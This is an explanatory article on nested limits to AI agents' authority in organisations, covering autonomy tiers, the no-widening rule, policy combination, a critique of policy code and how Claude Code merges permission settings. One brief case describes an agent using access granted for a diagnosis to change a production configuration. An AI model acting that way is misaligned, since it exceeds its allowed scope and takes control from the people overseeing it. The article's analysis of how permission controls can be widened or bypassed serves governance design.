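# Nested limits on AI authority in organisations: enterprise ceilings, project thresholds and the no-widening rule

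## What an organisation delegates when it lets an AI system act

Nested limits on AI authority are caps, set one inside another, on what an organisation's AI agents may do on its behalf. One maximum applies across the whole enterprise. Each business domain, such as customer service or finance, has its own maximum, which may be tighter, and each project within a domain has one that may be tighter still. Companies have long delegated spending power to managers in much the same way. They began to need similar limits for software when language models went from answering questions to making payments, changing records and writing to customers.

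An *agent* here is an AI system that takes actions through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that sends an email, changes a record or pays a refund. To handle a refund, for example, the model reads the customer's message and its own instructions, then requests a call to the refund tool for a specific order and amount. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. Most of the limits in this field apply after the model makes a request and before the request takes effect.

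People in the field do not agree on what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two well-known definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. An assistant that stops for approval at every step arguably meets only the second definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also finds no consensus and instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

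### Capability, access, authority and autonomy

A retailer's customer-service agent, for example, reads a customer's record, drafts a reply and pays a refund, but the retailer forbids it to delete data. Four facts about this agent are easy to confuse.

The agent's *capability* is what it is able to do. A model that can correctly call the refund tool can probably call a deletion tool too. The agent's *access* is what its credentials let it reach. The login that lets it update a customer record may also let it erase one, because whoever set up the database never separated the two permissions. Its *authority* is what the retailer permits it to do on the retailer's behalf. Deleting records is outside that authority even when the agent has the capability and access to do it. Its *autonomy* is how independently it may act within its authority, such as whether it pays a refund at once or waits for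 a person to agree.

Published guidance does not always distinguish authority from capability. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, but gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for action-space. That may be adequate for a risk assessment, but it is less helpful for setting limits, because it does not distinguish the tools an agent can use from those it is meant to use.

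*Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, by the PwC consultant Lavanya Subbarayalu, describes cases of this kind. In one, an insurer's agent confirmed to a customer in writing that a policy carried a 5% downside rider, when it had no such rider. The agent could read the product information, but nobody had decided what it was allowed to confirm to a particular customer, and three weeks passed before a human review caught the error. In another case, an agent diagnosed an IT fault and then used the access it had received for the diagnosis to change the production configuration. Subbarayalu names none of the firms, so these are illustrations more than evidence. The insurance case shows that a sentence sent to a customer can commit a company as surely as a payment does, which a list of the agent's tools can hide. Drafting a reply and sending it therefore call for separate decisions about authority.

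An AI agent's autonomy is also partly a choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision that need not follow from capability. They sketch five ways of running the same agent on the same request, from a user who directs every step to a user who only watches. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study found that experienced users of its coding agent shifted towards approving actions automatically, with top users letting it work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. The same users interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Experienced users may also bring different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trust, but the pattern is hard to explain as a fixed property of the model.

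*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation broadly, as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability and sets clear roles and boundaries. It seems doubtful that a company can transfer accountability to its own software. Gartner (2026), the research and advisory firm, and IMDA both hold that the organisation remains accountable for outcomes. If the agent pays the wrong customer, the retailer answers for it. So the retailer delegates authority over a certain *scope* (the resources, actions and data that the grant covers) and keeps the accountability. It needs a record of both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical work, explains that identity establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation limits the authority that passes to each agent.

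### Four tiers, and no standard scale

An *autonomy tier* states how independently an agent may act. The retailer uses four, with names from pravitech, in *The Autonomy Gradient*, an essay on the design of corporate AI systems:

- Observe: the agent reads and changes nothing.
- Propose: the agent prepares a reply or a transaction, and a human approves it before it takes effect.
- Execute: the agent acts by itself within set limits. Small refunds and password resets are typical.
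- Commit: the agent takes the most consequential actions, which bind the organisation. Signing a supply contract would be one.

No standard scale exists, as pravitech acknowledges, and it leaves each enterprise to decide whether three levels or seven suit its risks. Gartner's scale also has four levels, and the first is also called Observe, but the others are defined differently. At the second level, Advise, the agent drafts or recommends and a human carries out the action. At the third, Act with Approval, the agent carries out the action once a human has agreed to it. The retailer's Propose tier covers both, although they require different access. An Advise agent needs only read access, while an Act with Approval agent holds credentials that can change things, so the approval step is the only safeguard against a mistaken change. Gartner's fourth level, Act Autonomously, covers all greater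 degrees of autonomy.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil use two five-level scales. One rates what a system is technically capable of, from C1 to C5, and the other rates how much autonomy the company allows it, from A1 to A5. They compare this to human staff, since an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need a signature first.

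Reviewers decide in two steps. They first rate the system's capability, which determines which allowed levels are feasible. A C4 system, which can plan and complete open-ended work from a stated goal, could run at A4 or any lower level. Reviewers then pick the one feasible level that the company will authorise. They judge whether the risk at a given level is acceptable by weighing the potential impact, the reversibility of the actions, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person invokes the agent for each bounded task, the company should not deploy the system in its current form.

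ExxonMobil runs two systems this way. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its reviewers rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, under supervision, because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, advice only, because an engineer cannot easily undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. The two cases show that a large company can keep the two ratings apart in practice, but Zheng and colleagues give no error or incident rates for either system at any level, so it is unclear how much harm the lower level prevented. The ratings need not differ, since the paper allows a company to run a system at its feasible maximum where the company understands and manages the risks.

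The three scales translate into one another only roughly.

| Retailer's tier | Nearest level in Gartner | Nearest allowed level in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Level 1, Observe | A1 |
| Propose | Level 2, Advise, or Level 3, Act with Approval | A2, or A3 where a person approves each action |
| Execute | Level 4, Act Autonomously | A3 if the actions are reversible, otherwise A4 |
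| Commit | No separate level | A4 or A5 |

Other scales fit worse. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has six levels, L0 to L5, and cites an older ten-level scale for robots. In IMDA's case studies, the drug maker MSD sorts its agents into five levels, while the software firm Dayos sorts IT tickets into three tiers. The Dayos agent resolves the lowest-risk 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for the next 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%. Subbarayalu's five levels rank actions by consequence, so the numbers rise as the agent's freedom falls. At Level 2 the agent acts within limits, at Level 4 it proposes actions for a named human to approve, and Level 5 actions are reserved for humans. A manager who signs off "Level 4" with Gartner's scale in mind has therefore permitted close to the opposite of what they intended. An organisation can pick almost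 any scale, but it has to use the same one at every layer so that a project's setting can be compared with the enterprise's.

### Three layers and what each one knows

A *layer* is a level of the organisation that sets limits, and a *ceiling* is the most authority a layer allows anything beneath it. pravitech describes three layers. An AI governance council sets the enterprise maximum, such as a rule that no agent may change access controls by itself. A business unit narrows that maximum for its own domain. A project team sets the *thresholds*, which are the concrete limits for live operation, for example a maximum refund amount.

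The division is older than AI agents. In Special Publication 800-39, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out three tiers for managing information-security risk. The ITL Bulletin (2011), NIST's own summary, lists them as the organisation, the mission or business process, and the information system. Ron Ross, one of the principal authors, explained the reason in a NIST announcement: organisations had for decades managed risk one information system at a time, and the resulting narrow view constrained senior managers' decisions. The tiers organise risk management and do not by themselves cap anyone's authority, so they are a precedent for the layers more than for the no-widening rule that connects them.

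The argument for three layers is that no single layer has all the knowledge needed to set the limits. The council can see all the company's agents, its legal duties and the losses it is willing to bear. IMDA accordingly makes leaders responsible for defining permitted uses and limits on data access, and Subbarayalu would reserve for them the decision about which kinds of action stay with humans. But the council does not know whether a $250 refund is routine or suspicious. The customer-service managers do, because they know what orders usually cost, how people abuse the returns policy and what an unhappy customer is worth. They lack the project team's close knowledge of the particular agent, including which tools it holds, how it performed in testing and which connected system tends to fail. The project team, in turn, is badly placed to judge what the company as a whole can afford to lose.

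Real organisation charts are messier than this three-layer scheme. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore splits responsibility for a report-drafting agent among the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the unit that builds the software and the people who review the agent's drafts. Security staff usually work across all three layers. The scheme requires only that an identifiable layer be responsible for each limit.

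In computer security, *least privilege* is the principle that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about returns needs the order history but not the payroll. *Privilege creep*, another term from computer security, is the gradual growth of access or authority beyond what anyone decided to grant or what the work still needs. In Subbarayalu's example, an agent meant to read and summarise gains the power to send notices to outside partners when someone connects it to a new system, although nobody approved the wider scope and no written policy changed.

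### The retailer

The retailer is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. They apply to refunds that AI agents pay, and human staff follow separate rules.

| Layer | Who sets the limit | Highest tier | Most an agent may pay per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | AI governance council | Execute | $500 |
| Domain: customer service | Business unit | Execute | $300 |
| Project: returns chat | Project team | Execute | $200 |

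The customer-service agent from earlier works in the returns-chat project. Execute is the highest tier it may use, and most of its actions sit lower. It reads customer records at Observe. It drafts replies at Propose, so a member of staff approves each one before it goes out. It pays refunds at Execute, up to the project's threshold of $200. Deleting data is outside its scope at every tier. Commit is not in the table because the council doesn't allow it for any agent in the company, but the tier still names what the council has withheld.

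The returns-chat team has set its agent's refund limit at $200, so the agent may pay a customer who asks for $180 back. It may not pay $240 on its own, even though that is below both the domain's ceiling of $300 and the enterprise's ceiling of $500. A ceiling limits what the people at the next layer may grant, but it doesn't give the agents below it any authority. The team could lower its agent's limit to $100 without asking anyone. It could also raise the limit to $300, the most its domain allows, but not to $350. Likewise, the customer-service managers could not approve $600.

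Under the no-widening rule, each layer may narrow the authority it inherits from the layer above but never enlarge it.

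## The rule that a lower layer may narrow but never widen

In *The Autonomy Gradient*, pravitech writes the no-widening rule as a chain of inequalities:

effective tier ≤ project maximum ≤ domain maximum ≤ enterprise maximum

People set the three maximums in advance. The effective tier is what the agent may use right now, after any reduction for current conditions, such as a failing database. The retailer's settings satisfy the chain because all three layers allow Execute and the refund limits are $200 ≤ $300 ≤ $500.

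The chain describes settings that obey the rule, but it doesn't specify what the software should do when someone enters a setting that breaks it. Suppose the returns-chat team had asked for Commit and $600 instead of Execute and $200. The chain would be false, but the agent would still need limits to apply while a customer waited for a refund.

### Taking the minimum

One solution is to calculate the project's ceiling from all three layers, without relying on any of them to have entered a valid number:

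project ceiling = min(enterprise setting, domain setting, project setting)

For money, the minimum is the smallest amount, and for tiers it is the lowest in the order Observe < Propose < Execute < Commit.

| Layer | Tier entered | Refund limit entered | Ceiling after this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Execute | $500 | Execute, $500 |
| Domain: customer service | Execute | $300 | Execute, $300 |
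| Project: returns chat | Commit | $600 | Execute, $300 |

The team asked for Commit and $600, but the layers above limit it to Execute and $300. Each value in the right-hand column is the minimum of the value above it and the new setting, so the values can only stay level or fall from one row to the next, and the inequality holds whatever settings people enter.

Current conditions add one more value to the calculation. If the order database fails and the retailer trusts the agent only to draft refunds during the outage, the effective tier is min(Execute, Propose), which is Propose. Good conditions can't raise the tier above Execute.

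### Limits with several parts

A grant of authority usually covers more than a tier and a sum of money. It may list the tools an agent can use, the data it can read and the approvals it needs. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) presents MAPL, a policy language for such grants, in which a department's policy extends the company's and a team's policy extends the department's. Each policy lists allowed resources, denied resources and constraints such as numeric limits. To combine two policies, the software keeps only the resources that both allow (the intersection), denies every resource that either denies (the union) and applies the smaller of any two numeric limits.

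Combining allowed lists means keeping only the items they share, while combining denied lists means keeping every item, because a longer list of permissions lets an agent do more and a longer list of prohibitions lets it do less. Suppose the retailer also controls how its agents pay refunds. The enterprise allows card refunds, store credit and bank transfers. Customer service allows card refunds and store credit, and the returns-chat team enters card refunds and bank transfers. Only card refunds appear on all three lists, so the agent may use only those. If the enterprise prohibits refunds on gift cards and customer service prohibits refunds to accounts less than a week old, the agent must respect both prohibitions.

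Rajagopalan and Rao use these operations to derive two results that together amount to the no-widening rule. Adding a policy to the combination never enlarges the set of permitted operations, and if any layer denies a resource, it stays denied whatever the other layers allow.

Requirements accumulate in the same way as prohibitions. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania define a combined policy that requires human approval if either of its inputs does, and requires every record that either input requires. Its budget is the smaller of the two inputs' budgets. This works for a cap on a single grant, but totals shared among several agents need an extra condition.

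The layers can be combined in any order, and counting one twice doesn't change the result. The smallest of $500, $300 and $200 is $200 in any order, even if $300 is listed twice. The same is true of intersections, unions and the rule that approval is needed if any layer requires it. Tripathi and colleagues prove this for each part of a policy separately, which proves it for the whole policy. This is useful because a company's policies may reach the software from several places, sometimes late and sometimes in duplicate. If the most recently loaded setting replaced the others, the result would depend on which file arrived last.

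They also prove that the combined policy is no stricter than it has to be, because any policy that satisfies both inputs is at least as strict. With an enterprise ceiling of $500 and a domain ceiling of $300, the calculation returns $300. A limit of $250 would also satisfy both ceilings, but neither requires a limit that low.

A project can also answer to several domains without ranking them, although a chain of inequalities suggests that it has only one. The returns-chat project, for example, might answer to both finance and customer service. If finance caps refunds at $150, the calculation includes that limit too, and the agent may pay up to $150 even if customer service raises its own limit as far as the enterprise allows. If the project could choose which domain's limit applies to each refund, the laxer limit would apply to any refund above the stricter one.

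When two domains both set limits on an agent, there may be no action that both allow. If customer service allows only card refunds and finance allows only store credit, the agent can't refund anyone, which is safe but useless. No formula can determine which limit should be relaxed, so the retailer needs a person at the enterprise layer who can decide.

Some policy systems deliberately let a permission override a prohibition. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* describes a 2026 design in which an organisation prohibits the export of any regulated dataset, but an agent may export one if it presents a credential signed by an issuer named in the policy. A priority rule ranks that permission above the prohibition. Under a pure intersection, the prohibition would win. An enterprise could get the same result without priorities by writing the exception into its own limit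 ("no exports without a compliance credential"), since the layer that owns a ceiling may define it in any way. A domain could not add that exception afterwards, because that would widen what the enterprise allows.

### Rejecting a request or clamping it

If the team asks for $600 under a $300 ceiling, the software can refuse to save the setting or *clamp* the request, which means reducing it to $300 and continuing.

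*DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for permissions that one agent passes to another, takes the strict approach of rejecting a grant that is wider than its parent instead of trimming it. It compares the two grants on five points: the purpose, the sensitivity labels of the data, the operations, the places the output may go and how many more times the permission can be passed on. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may create a helper that formats the summary for the user. If the helper's grant also names an external web address as a destination, the software rejects the whole grant before the helper receives any work.

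Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, clamp instead. They study agents that change after a user has authorised them, by storing new memories or acquiring tools. The user's original grant fixes a ceiling *B*, a set of permitted effects. Whatever authority the system later proposes for the agent, the software activates only the part that lies inside the ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ *B*

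With rejection, the team learns that it asked for too much, but one bad field blocks an otherwise good configuration and could keep an agent offline over a setting it would never have used. Clamping keeps the agent running and works well when a ceiling falls. When customer service lowers its limit from $300 to $100 during a wave of fraud, every project beneath it drops to $100 at once, without separate edits. But if nobody notices the clamping, the returns-chat team may go on believing that its agent can pay $600, and an auditor who reads the project's settings will believe it too.

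Clamping is also wrong for an individual action. If a customer is owed $400 and the ceiling is $300, paying $300 leaves the customer $100 short and the records showing a refund that nobody requested. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, therefore tie each permission to one exact action, with its amount and recipient already filled in, and deny any substitute. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) is looser and lists "modify" among the results a policy check can return, along with allow, deny and approve. Modifying an action may be harmless when it removes an unneeded attachment from an email, but with a payment it is safer to refuse or to refer the full request to a person.

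There is a less obvious problem with clamping, which appears only when ceilings rise. Suppose the software clamps the team's request but keeps the original in its database:

| Event | Enterprise | Domain | Stored request | Project ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team enters its request | Execute, $500 | Execute, $300 | Commit, $600 | Execute, $300 |
| The council raises the maximum for a purchasing pilot | Commit, $1,000 | Execute, $300 | Commit, $600 | Execute, $300 |
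| Customer service raises its maximum for a different project | Commit, $1,000 | Commit, $800 | Commit, $600 | Commit, $600 |

On the last line, the returns-chat agent gains the power to bind the company and its refund limit doubles. The council was thinking about purchasing, and the customer-service managers about another project. Only the project team ever asked for Commit in returns chat, and they may have entered it a year earlier and since left. Nobody decided, on the day it happened, that this agent should have this authority. Yet the minimum is correct on every line, and no layer ever exceeded the one above. The rule compares the layers at a single moment and does not restrict how authority changes over time.

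The simplest remedy is to store what the layers above granted instead of what the team requested. The database would hold Execute and $300, and if the ceiling later rose, the project's limits would stay the same until someone applied again. Rejecting the original request has the same effect, because no stored request remains to take effect later.

Wu and colleagues offer a stronger remedy, designed for single high-risk actions. Each approval records the exact versions of the higher policy, which they call the Root Policy, and the lower one. If either version changes before the action takes effect, the approval lapses and the system must decide again, even when the new policy is provably no more permissive than the old. Applying this to a project's standing settings would create a lot of work, because every edit by the council would send every project back for review. A retailer could reasonably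 let a lower ceiling take effect at once and ask projects to apply again only when the ceiling rises. Zhang and Zhang use a similar rule beneath their fixed ceiling, letting authority shrink freely but grow only when the grant's conditions for evidence are met.

It seems best to reject a setting that exceeds the ceiling when a person saves it, because someone is there to read the error, and to clamp it to the ceiling when the agent runs, because the ceiling may have fallen since the last edit. A milder form of the problem remains. If customer service cuts its limit to $100 and restores it to $300 six months later, a project that once had a valid approval for $300 returns to it automatically, although the conditions under which someone approved it may no longer hold.

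### Blank settings, defaults and floors

People often leave settings empty, so software needs a rule for what a blank means. Rajagopalan and Rao treat a missing policy as adding no constraint. Wu and colleagues likewise treat an empty lower policy as permitting everything, which leaves only the higher policy in force. This is harmless when the software applies the minimum of the limits at all layers. A blank project limit under a $300 domain limit still gives $300, whether the blank means "unlimited" or "inherit from above". The two meanings differ when the software checks only the project's own setting, because a blank read as "unlimited" would let the agent refund any amount. They also differ when every layer is blank, because there is nothing to inherit.

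A missing list has a different effect from an empty one. If the returns-chat project has no list of allowed payment methods, it inherits the domain's list. If its list has no entries, the intersection with the domain's list is empty, so the agent may not use any payment method. A settings form that stores both cases as an empty box loses this distinction.

Even inheritance that widens nothing can give an agent authority that nobody chose. If someone left the refund limit blank when creating a project, the project would start at $300, the most its domain permits. The consultancy Inteq reports that at one client, before anyone drew up an inventory of decisions, an agent's effective authority was whatever the configuration defaults allowed. This is an anecdote from a firm that sells such inventories, but the mechanism is plausible. The retailer can avoid the problem by having a blank project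 limit grant nothing, since the project is where an agent gets its authority. A blank domain limit can still mean no added restriction, because the domain only limits what projects may grant.

A *default* is the value that applies when nobody has chosen one. It can sit anywhere below the ceiling, and a lower layer may raise or lower it. If the enterprise set a default of $50 per refund, the returns-chat team could still choose $200, because the enterprise's ceiling would still be $500. Lowering the default to $25 would affect only the projects that had never chosen a limit. To restrain returns chat, the enterprise would have to lower the ceiling, for example to $100.

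A *floor* is a minimum that lower layers must meet. The AI vendor Rotascale describes enterprise governance as setting floors, to which business domains add requirements. Its floors include prohibitions that apply to every agent and rules on what to log and how long to keep it. A floor on safeguards has the same effect on authority as a ceiling, because a larger safeguard leaves the agent with less freedom. The software therefore uses the larger number when two layers set different minimums. If the enterprise requires logs to be kept for at least 90 days, customer service may require 180 days but not 30.

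The no-widening rule doesn't guarantee an agent any minimum authority, since a lower layer may narrow that authority to nothing. If the retailer wanted every customer-facing agent to be able to hand a conversation to a person, whatever else its project removes, it would have to require that ability separately at the enterprise level.

### When one limit is narrower than another

Two different dollar limits can always be ranked by strictness, but whole policies often can't. Suppose the returns-chat agent may refund up to $200 and read only the order history. The team proposes to lower the refund limit to $100 and, in return, let the agent read full customer records. The new policy is stricter on money but looser on data, so neither policy is narrower than the other. Such policies are usually called *incomparable*.

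Tripathi and colleagues count one policy as at least as strict as another only if it is at least as strict in every part, so a tighter limit in one part cannot offset a looser one in another. They permit a risk score that adds up several kinds of danger, but only to rank actions that already satisfy every limit. If the retailer used such a score to judge whether a setting was narrower, the team could gain access to customer records by lowering its refund cap.

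Incomparable limits can still be combined. The minimum of the two settings above is $100 with order history only, which is stricter than either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes permission sets of this kind as a lattice. In a lattice, any two elements have a largest element below both, even when neither is below the other. A minimum therefore always exists, even for two domains with quite different concerns.

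If customer service allows its projects to read full customer records, the no-widening rule permits the returns-chat team's swap, because both the old and the new setting lie within the domain's ceiling. Compared with last week's setting, though, the new one gives the agent access to additional data. Zhang and Zhang treat an incomparable change as they treat an expansion, so it needs supporting evidence before it takes effect. That seems logically right to me, since any incomparable change contains an expansion somewhere.

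The comparison also depends on what the words in a policy mean. *Overlaying Governance*, a 2026 framework for delegation to agents, notes that passing on reduced authority requires a "semantic ordering" of scopes, and that this ordering is still specific to each field. Software can determine that $200 is less than $300, but it can determine that "customers in Germany" is narrower than "customers in the EU" only if someone has specified that Germany is in the EU. The retailer has to decide, as a business matter, whether store credit is narrower than a card refund before any program can check it.

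Wu and colleagues warn that a later version number, a name or extra rules don't prove that a new policy is tighter. An added rule narrows a policy if actions must satisfy every rule, but one such as "also allow refunds for loyalty members" widens it. A new policy passes their test if, in all circumstances, it allows only actions that the old policy would also have allowed. A project limit of $250 on weekdays and $350 at weekends fails against a ceiling of $300, even though it averages less than $300 over the week.

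Numbered levels can hide the same difficulty because numbering implies an order. Subbarayalu's levels rise with the consequences of an action, so the agent has less independence at Level 4 than at Level 3. At Level 3, the agent acts and a human reviews the result immediately afterwards, while a rollback is still possible, whereas at Level 4 a human must approve the action first.

In her example, an agent with a Level 3 ceiling may not start a sub-agent for a Level 4 action. This makes sense if the levels describe kinds of action. Payments to vendors belong to Level 4, so an agent limited to Level 3 may not even draft them. But the rule is puzzling if the levels are degrees of freedom, because an agent trusted to act first and be reviewed later may not ask for permission beforehand.

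A scale ordered by consequence can support rejecting an action, but it can't safely support clamping. The minimum of 4 and 3 is 3, so software that clamped a vendor payment from Level 4 to Level 3 would replace approval before the payment with review after it. The payment would be just as large but would have lost its main safeguard. Subbarayalu avoids this problem by blocking the action. A "maximum of Level 5" would also be odd, because it would name actions that belong to humans and that an agent may never complete.

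The retailer uses scope to list the kinds of action an agent may take and a separate tier to state how independently it may act. Its scale isn't purely about independence either, because the definition of Commit refers to consequences. The tiers are still ordered, because each lets the agent do more without a person than the one below.

### The rule in policy code

pravitech also gives a short program, labelled as simplified, that is meant to enforce the inequality. The program uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. Other software sends OPA a query, such as whether an agent may pay a refund, and OPA returns a result by applying rules written in a language called Rego.

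The program's default tier is "advisory", which corresponds to the retailer's Propose. It raises the tier to "execute" if the refund is at most $500, the evidence-quality score is at least 0.92, the session has had fewer than three refunds, the connected systems are healthy and no cooldown from a recent downgrade is running. It also requires `input.project_max_tier == "execute"`. This last condition is the program's only use of the inheritance rule, and it has several faults.

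The program has a $500 limit written into its code. It never reads the domain's or the enterprise's maximum, so it can't take the minimum of them. For the returns-chat agent, it would approve a $450 refund, which is more than twice the project's limit and well over the domain's.

Testing for equality is also wrong for an ordered scale. A project with a maximum of Commit fails the test because "commit" is not the same word as "execute", so its agent falls back to drafting and has less authority despite the higher maximum. A project with a maximum of Observe also fails and receives "advisory", so its agent may prepare refunds when it should only read. The second case breaks the inequality the program is meant to enforce, because a default applies whenever no other rule matches, as Open Policy Agent's *rego_type_error* page explains, and the program never compares that default with a ceiling.

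The program reads the project maximum from `input`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, `input` holds the information that the calling software sends with its query, while information loaded separately sits under `data`. The program therefore accepts whatever maximum the caller supplies. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* page says this approach is as secure as the connection to OPA, assuming the caller gathers the information securely. If the caller is the service that runs the agent, a bug or an intruder there can raise the ceiling by sending a different value.

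Tripathi and colleagues put a bound on what a correct calculation can achieve when its facts may be wrong:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

Properly taking the minimum reduces the last term but not the first, which is where a false project maximum belongs. A separate service could compute the minimum and send a trustworthy result to pravitech's program, but the program cannot check that this happened, and the fault with Observe would remain.

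A corrected version reads the ceilings from a central store and computes one answer:

```
Tier order: Observe < Propose < Execute < Commit

decide_refund(request):
    if system health is red: return HALT

    project = look up the agent's verified identity in the registry
    layers  = enterprise, every domain of the project, and the project,
              all read from the central policy store

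    if enterprise or project has no approved tier, refund limit
       or list of payment methods: return DENY

    max_tier   = lowest tier set by any layer
    max_refund = smallest refund limit set by any layer
    methods    = intersection of the payment-method lists that layers set
    forbidden  = union of all prohibitions

    if request.method is not in methods: return DENY
    if request matches anything in forbidden: return DENY

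    tier = min(max_tier, tier that current evidence supports)

    if tier >= Execute and request.amount <= max_refund: return EXECUTE
    if tier >= Propose: return PROPOSE
    return DENY
```

With the retailer's real settings, the agent pays a refund of $180 and sends refunds of $240 and $450 to a member of staff. If the team had entered Commit and $600, the agent could pay up to $300. An agent in an Observe project gets DENY for any refund.

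Computing one tier also avoids a conflict between rules. As a quick repair, a programmer might add a separate rule for "commit" next to the one for "execute". If both sets of conditions were true at once, Open Policy Agent (OPA) would stop with an error. OPA's *eval_conflict_error* page states that such a rule can't produce two different values.

OPA can load the ceilings from a bundle, a package of policies and data that it downloads periodically from a central server. Policy and data always arrive together, but changes are delayed. In the documentation's example, the server copies new data every five minutes and OPA fetches a bundle every two, so a change can take up to seven minutes to arrive. If customer service cut its refund limit to $100 during a fraud, the returns-chat agent could keep paying $200 refunds for up to seven minutes.

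## How real products combine settings from several layers

Software that runs agents usually reads the same setting from more than one place. A security team deploys one file, a project team commits another and an individual developer keeps a third, and the software has to combine them into one value. Taking the minimum is one way to do this, but real products mix three methods.

*Override* replaces one layer's value with another's. *Union* lets the agent do whatever at least one layer permits. *Intersection* lets it do only what every layer permits.

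Take the retailer's payment methods again: customer service allows card refunds and store credit, and the returns-chat team enters card refunds and bank transfers.

| Method | What the agent may use | Does the domain's limit hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Override, project wins | Card refunds, bank transfers | No |
| Override, domain wins | Card refunds, store credit | Yes |
| Union | Card refunds, store credit, bank transfers | No |
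| Intersection | Card refunds | Yes |

The intersection of the domain's list and the project's list never contains an entry that is missing from the domain's list. Taking the union of the two lists, or letting the project's list replace the domain's, can introduce such entries, so these methods are safe only if someone checks beforehand that everything in the project's list is also in the domain's.

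If the domain's setting always overrides the project's, the result is *D*, so the project can't widen or narrow the agent's permissions. The agent may issue store credit even though the returns-chat team left it off its list. Of these methods, only intersection enforces the no-widening rule by itself and still lets the lower layer be stricter.

Claude Code, roughly speaking, takes the union of each list across all layers, so an entry added to an allow list widens authority and an entry added to a deny list narrows it.

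### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. The retailer's engineers might use it to maintain the returns-chat software. In documentation from autumn 2026, Anthropic ranks five levels of settings, with the highest precedence first:

1. Managed settings, which the organisation deploys.
2. Command-line settings, which a developer passes at the start of a session and which last only for that session.
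3. Project local settings, a developer's own file for one project.
4. Shared project settings, a file the team commits to the project's code repository.
5. User settings, a developer's own file for every project.

Only managed settings resemble an enterprise ceiling. Among the other settings, a developer's private file overrides the file the whole team agreed on, which works better for preferences than for limits.

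When a setting takes a single value, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets it. If the team's file selects one model and a developer's local file selects another, that developer's sessions use the local choice. A managed value overrides both files, but it isn't always binding. For example, the managed `model` setting is only a default, because a developer can choose a different model with a command-line flag. An organisation that wants to restrict the choice has to list the permitted models in `availableModels`.

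Overrides matter more when the setting controls approvals. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could make this mode the default, including one that came with a cloned repository. Claude Code now ignores that default in both project settings files. A developer can still choose the mode in user settings or for one session, unless an administrator turns it off with `disableBypassPermissionsMode`.

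#### Permission rules

Permission rules name a tool, often with a pattern for its input, and come in three kinds. An allow rule lets the action run without approval, an ask rule prompts the developer first, and a deny rule blocks the action. In the retailer's terms, an allow rule puts an action at Execute and an ask rule at Propose.

Claude Code merges the rules from every level. It then checks the deny rules, the ask rules and the allow rules, in that order, and applies the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority. As Anthropic explains, a deny rule for every command beginning with `aws` also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names that exact command. The level of the rule doesn't matter either, so a deny rule set by the developer or the project blocks something the other allows.

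Allow rules have the opposite effect. If the managed file lets the test suite run without a prompt and a developer's file adds the deployment command, both run without a prompt. Anthropic gave a similar example in July 2026, using the list of folders that commands in the *sandbox* (a restricted environment) may write to. Managed settings list `/opt/company-tools`, a user adds `~/.kube`, and the final configuration contains both. Because `~/.kube` commonly holds credentials for a company's server clusters, this is a substantial addition for a lower layer to make alone.

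Leaving a command off the managed allow list therefore doesn't stop a developer's file from allowing it. To require a person's approval, the administrator has to write an ask rule for that command, which prompts even when a developer's file allows it. The rule should name the command, such as `git push`, because a blanket ask rule for all shell commands doesn't, by default, prompt for commands that run inside the sandbox.

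Claude Code applies allow rules from a repository only after the developer accepts a dialog listing what the folder would grant, while ask and deny rules apply immediately. This protects the developer from a stranger's repository. It protects the organisation less, because the developer, rather than anyone at the layer above, approves the wider authority.

#### Closing the allow list

Organisations that want a real ceiling in Anthropic's Claude Code can set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which is available only in managed settings. Claude Code then ignores permission rules from user and project files instead of combining them with the organisation's rules.

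The setting has the same drawback as that override. In July 2026, Anthropic described it as blocking all allow, ask and deny rules from user and project settings. If the returns-chat team had denied access to its folder of customer complaints, the company would remove that protection by turning the setting on. The team could move the rule into the managed file, if the administrators agreed, or write a *hook*, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. But a separate managed setting can turn off the team's hooks too.

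Claude Code handles network access better than permission rules. When `allowManagedDomainsOnly` is on, only the organisation can add to the list of permitted internet domains, but every level, including a project, can still block domains. The equivalent lock for sandbox read paths works the same way. It's hard to see why permission rules should differ, since a deny rule from a lower layer only reduces authority.

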